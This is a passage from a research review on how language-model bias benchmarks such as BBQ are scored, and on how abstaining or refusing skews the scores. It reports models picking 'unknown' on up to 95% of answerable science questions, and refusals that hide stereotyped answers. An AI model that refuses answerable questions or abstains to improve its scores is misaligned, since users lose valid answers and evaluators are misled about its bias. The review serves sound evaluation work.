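Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, examined how tuning a base model to follow instructions changes these answers. The current version of the paper, from 2025, covers 30 models and more than a million prompts. It uses BBQ's standard scores, which start with the direction of the answers other than "unknown":

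lean = 2 × (stereotypical answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1.

The score for ambiguous questions is then

ambiguous score = (1 − share of correct "unknown" answers) × lean.

The researchers multiply both scores by 100, so 100 is fully stereotypical, −100 is fully anti-stereotypical and 0 is neutral. A model can bring its score on ambiguous questions closer to 0 by answering "unknown" more often, even if its other answers stay just as stereotypical.

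| Model | Lean before tuning | Lean after | Ambiguous score before | Ambiguous score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.37 | 4.78 | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.67 | 30.97 | 11.95 | 15.71 |

According to the formula, if tuning had changed only the share of "unknown" answers, both ambiguous scores would have fallen to about 9. Extra "unknown" answers therefore account for part of the larger model's improvement, but its remaining answers also became much more balanced. In the smaller model, they hid part of a deterioration. (Averaging the study's scores for gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion gives 18.1 and 15.2 instead of 18.59 and 15.71, but the pattern is the same.)

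The smaller model improved on gender, where its ambiguous score fell from 25.3 to 19.9, but got worse on religion, where the score rose from 5.8 to 17.9. Jeong and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly replaced anti-stereotypical answers with "unknown" and left the stereotypical ones in place. Their counts give this little support, since over the four categories tuning changed 2,144 anti-stereotypical answers and 2,133 stereotypical ones to "unknown".

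Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a set of questions that offer two people as answers and no "unknown" option. Tuned models that had often chosen "unknown" on BBQ leaned towards stereotyped answers here, especially small models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They conclude that abstaining hides bias instead of removing it.

That is too strong as a general conclusion. Their appendix reports that the models that did choose on UnQover tended to give more balanced answers than on BBQ, and that several tuned models still declined to choose. The two benchmarks also use different questions. A cleaner test would use the same questions with and without an "unknown" option.

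Rath shows how much the option not to choose a person can distort a comparison. The study trained small models to imitate larger ones and tested them on BBQ questions whose text contradicts the stereotype. One model chose a person on 99% of these questions before training but only 60% afterwards. Its bias score seemed to improve by 20 percentage points, but it improved by less than 5 points among the questions where the model chose someone. Rath therefore recommends publishing the share of questions where the model chooses someone next to the score.

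Some of Rath's other models learned to pick the option whether or not it was right. After training on examples of refusals, they chose it on up to 95% of science questions, all of which had a correct answer. When the option was absent, they were about as accurate as before the training.

### Explicit and implicit tasks

An explicit task is obviously about bias, such as asking which of two groups deserves a job. An implicit task tests whether the model reveals an association while doing something else. If alignment mainly teaches a model to recognise tests of bias, the model should do better on explicit tasks than on implicit ones.

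Kumar and colleagues report this pattern in *Redirected, Not Removed*. Besides the fill-in-the-blank task, they gave their seven models six other tasks and calculated the share of answered prompts with a stereotypical choice. Their headline finding is that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. A finding that standard benchmarks miss most bias also suits a vendor of AI security. These are some of the scores:

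| Model | Decisions (explicit) | Judging which sentence is plausible (explicit) | Completing a sentence (implicit) | Choosing how a story continues (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.910 | 0.156 | 0.871 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.000 | 0.696 | 0.574 | 0.245 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.000 | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.384 |

The study's tables don't support the headline as a general rule. On the decision prompts, the most explicit task, models chose the stereotype 98% of the time on average, compared with 81.5% for sentence completion. GPT-5.4-mini, which the study presents as the sharpest example, stereotyped more on the explicit task. Four of the seven models averaged higher on explicit tasks than on implicit ones. All seven scored below 0.4 on choosing how a story continues, which is an implicit task.

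The scores also aren't fully comparable, because the story task offers a stereotypical, a neutral and an irrelevant option, while in sentence completion a judging model decides whether the text contains a stereotype. The results show that a model's score depends heavily on the task, but not that explicitness is the reason.

The refusal rates are more consistent with the headline claim. Models refused 16.1% of decision prompts and 9.7% of sentence completions. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused more often when the descriptor was negative, and this held for all nine types of bias, not just race and caste. The difference was 10 percentage points for political groups but less than 1 point for social class and for accents.

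Refusals don't account for all the missing answers, though. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the 2,478 decision prompts, but its score covers only 1,227 answers, about half. About 28% of the prompts were neither refused nor scored. GPT-OSS-120B's perfect stereotype score on the same task is based on 136 answers.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (*Aligned but Blind*, 2025) found clearer evidence that explicit and implicit tasks give different results, and proposed a cause. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". The implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

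| Share of responses that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5%. When they included a statement that "black" and "white" were colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model interprets the ambiguous words as colours, so the prompt doesn't trigger what the model learned about avoiding racial bias. The internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B fits this account, since the base version represented both the racial and colour meanings, while the aligned version mostly represented the colours.

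To reduce the bias, they trained the aligned 8B model to recognize race, using 431 examples in which "black" and "white" are racial terms. Changing only the early layers, which process the text first, reduced the implicit figure from 97.3% to 42.3%, slightly below the neutral 50%. The explicit figure also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

Refusals need to be counted here too. Training all the layers reduced the explicit bias figure to 0.5%, but the share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 16.8%. When only the early layers were trained, that share was 3.7%.

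The original result may not be racial bias. If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect the colour's associations in English rather than an association with Black people. Sun and colleagues count any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial. The effect also disappeared with names, so it may not arise in stories and personas where a character's race is clear. The broader idea that alignment works only when a model recognises the group would also explain why dialect still brought out stereotypes in Hofmann and colleagues' study.

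An evaluator can test this idea by varying how openly the task asks about bias while keeping the groups and the trait the same. If the trait is resilience, one prompt could ask whether one group is more resilient than the other, another could ask the model to choose between two colleagues, one from each group, for a stressful job, and a third could ask for a story about a nurse from each group. Reporting results and refusal rates separately for each task would show whether the model describes the groups more evenly or has only learned to decline the obvious questions.

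### When declining is the right answer

Models should refuse some prompts. "Why are Black women so angry?" presupposes a stereotype, and answering it directly means accepting that stereotype. Kumar and colleagues say an ideal model would refuse to choose between two castes for a seat at a feast, and Khorramrouz and Levy say it would refuse abusive requests about every group. Jeong and colleagues treat "unknown" as the fair answer when a question gives no basis for choosing. Penalising all refusals would push developers to make models answer such prompts.

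Evaluators can avoid this by sorting the prompts before they run the test. Refusing an ordinary request, such as one for a story or a reference letter, is a failure. For requests that ask for abuse or presuppose a stereotype, a rising refusal rate is an improvement as long as it rises for every group. The most useful measure for these requests is the stereotype rate over all prompts, because the aim is to keep such text from appearing. People may reasonably disagree about how to classify some prompts, such as those asking a model to describe itself as an Asian woman, so the evaluator should publish the classification with the results.

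A model can also reject the premise and still say something useful. Leidinger and Rogers found a few such responses. Mistral-7B used "pride and admiration" to complete a question about the way old women should look at themselves in the mirror, and Llama-2 completed one about Asian parents by calling their strictness a common stereotype. Both should count as answers without a stereotype, but a word list could easily flag the second as stereotyped because the response repeats "strict".
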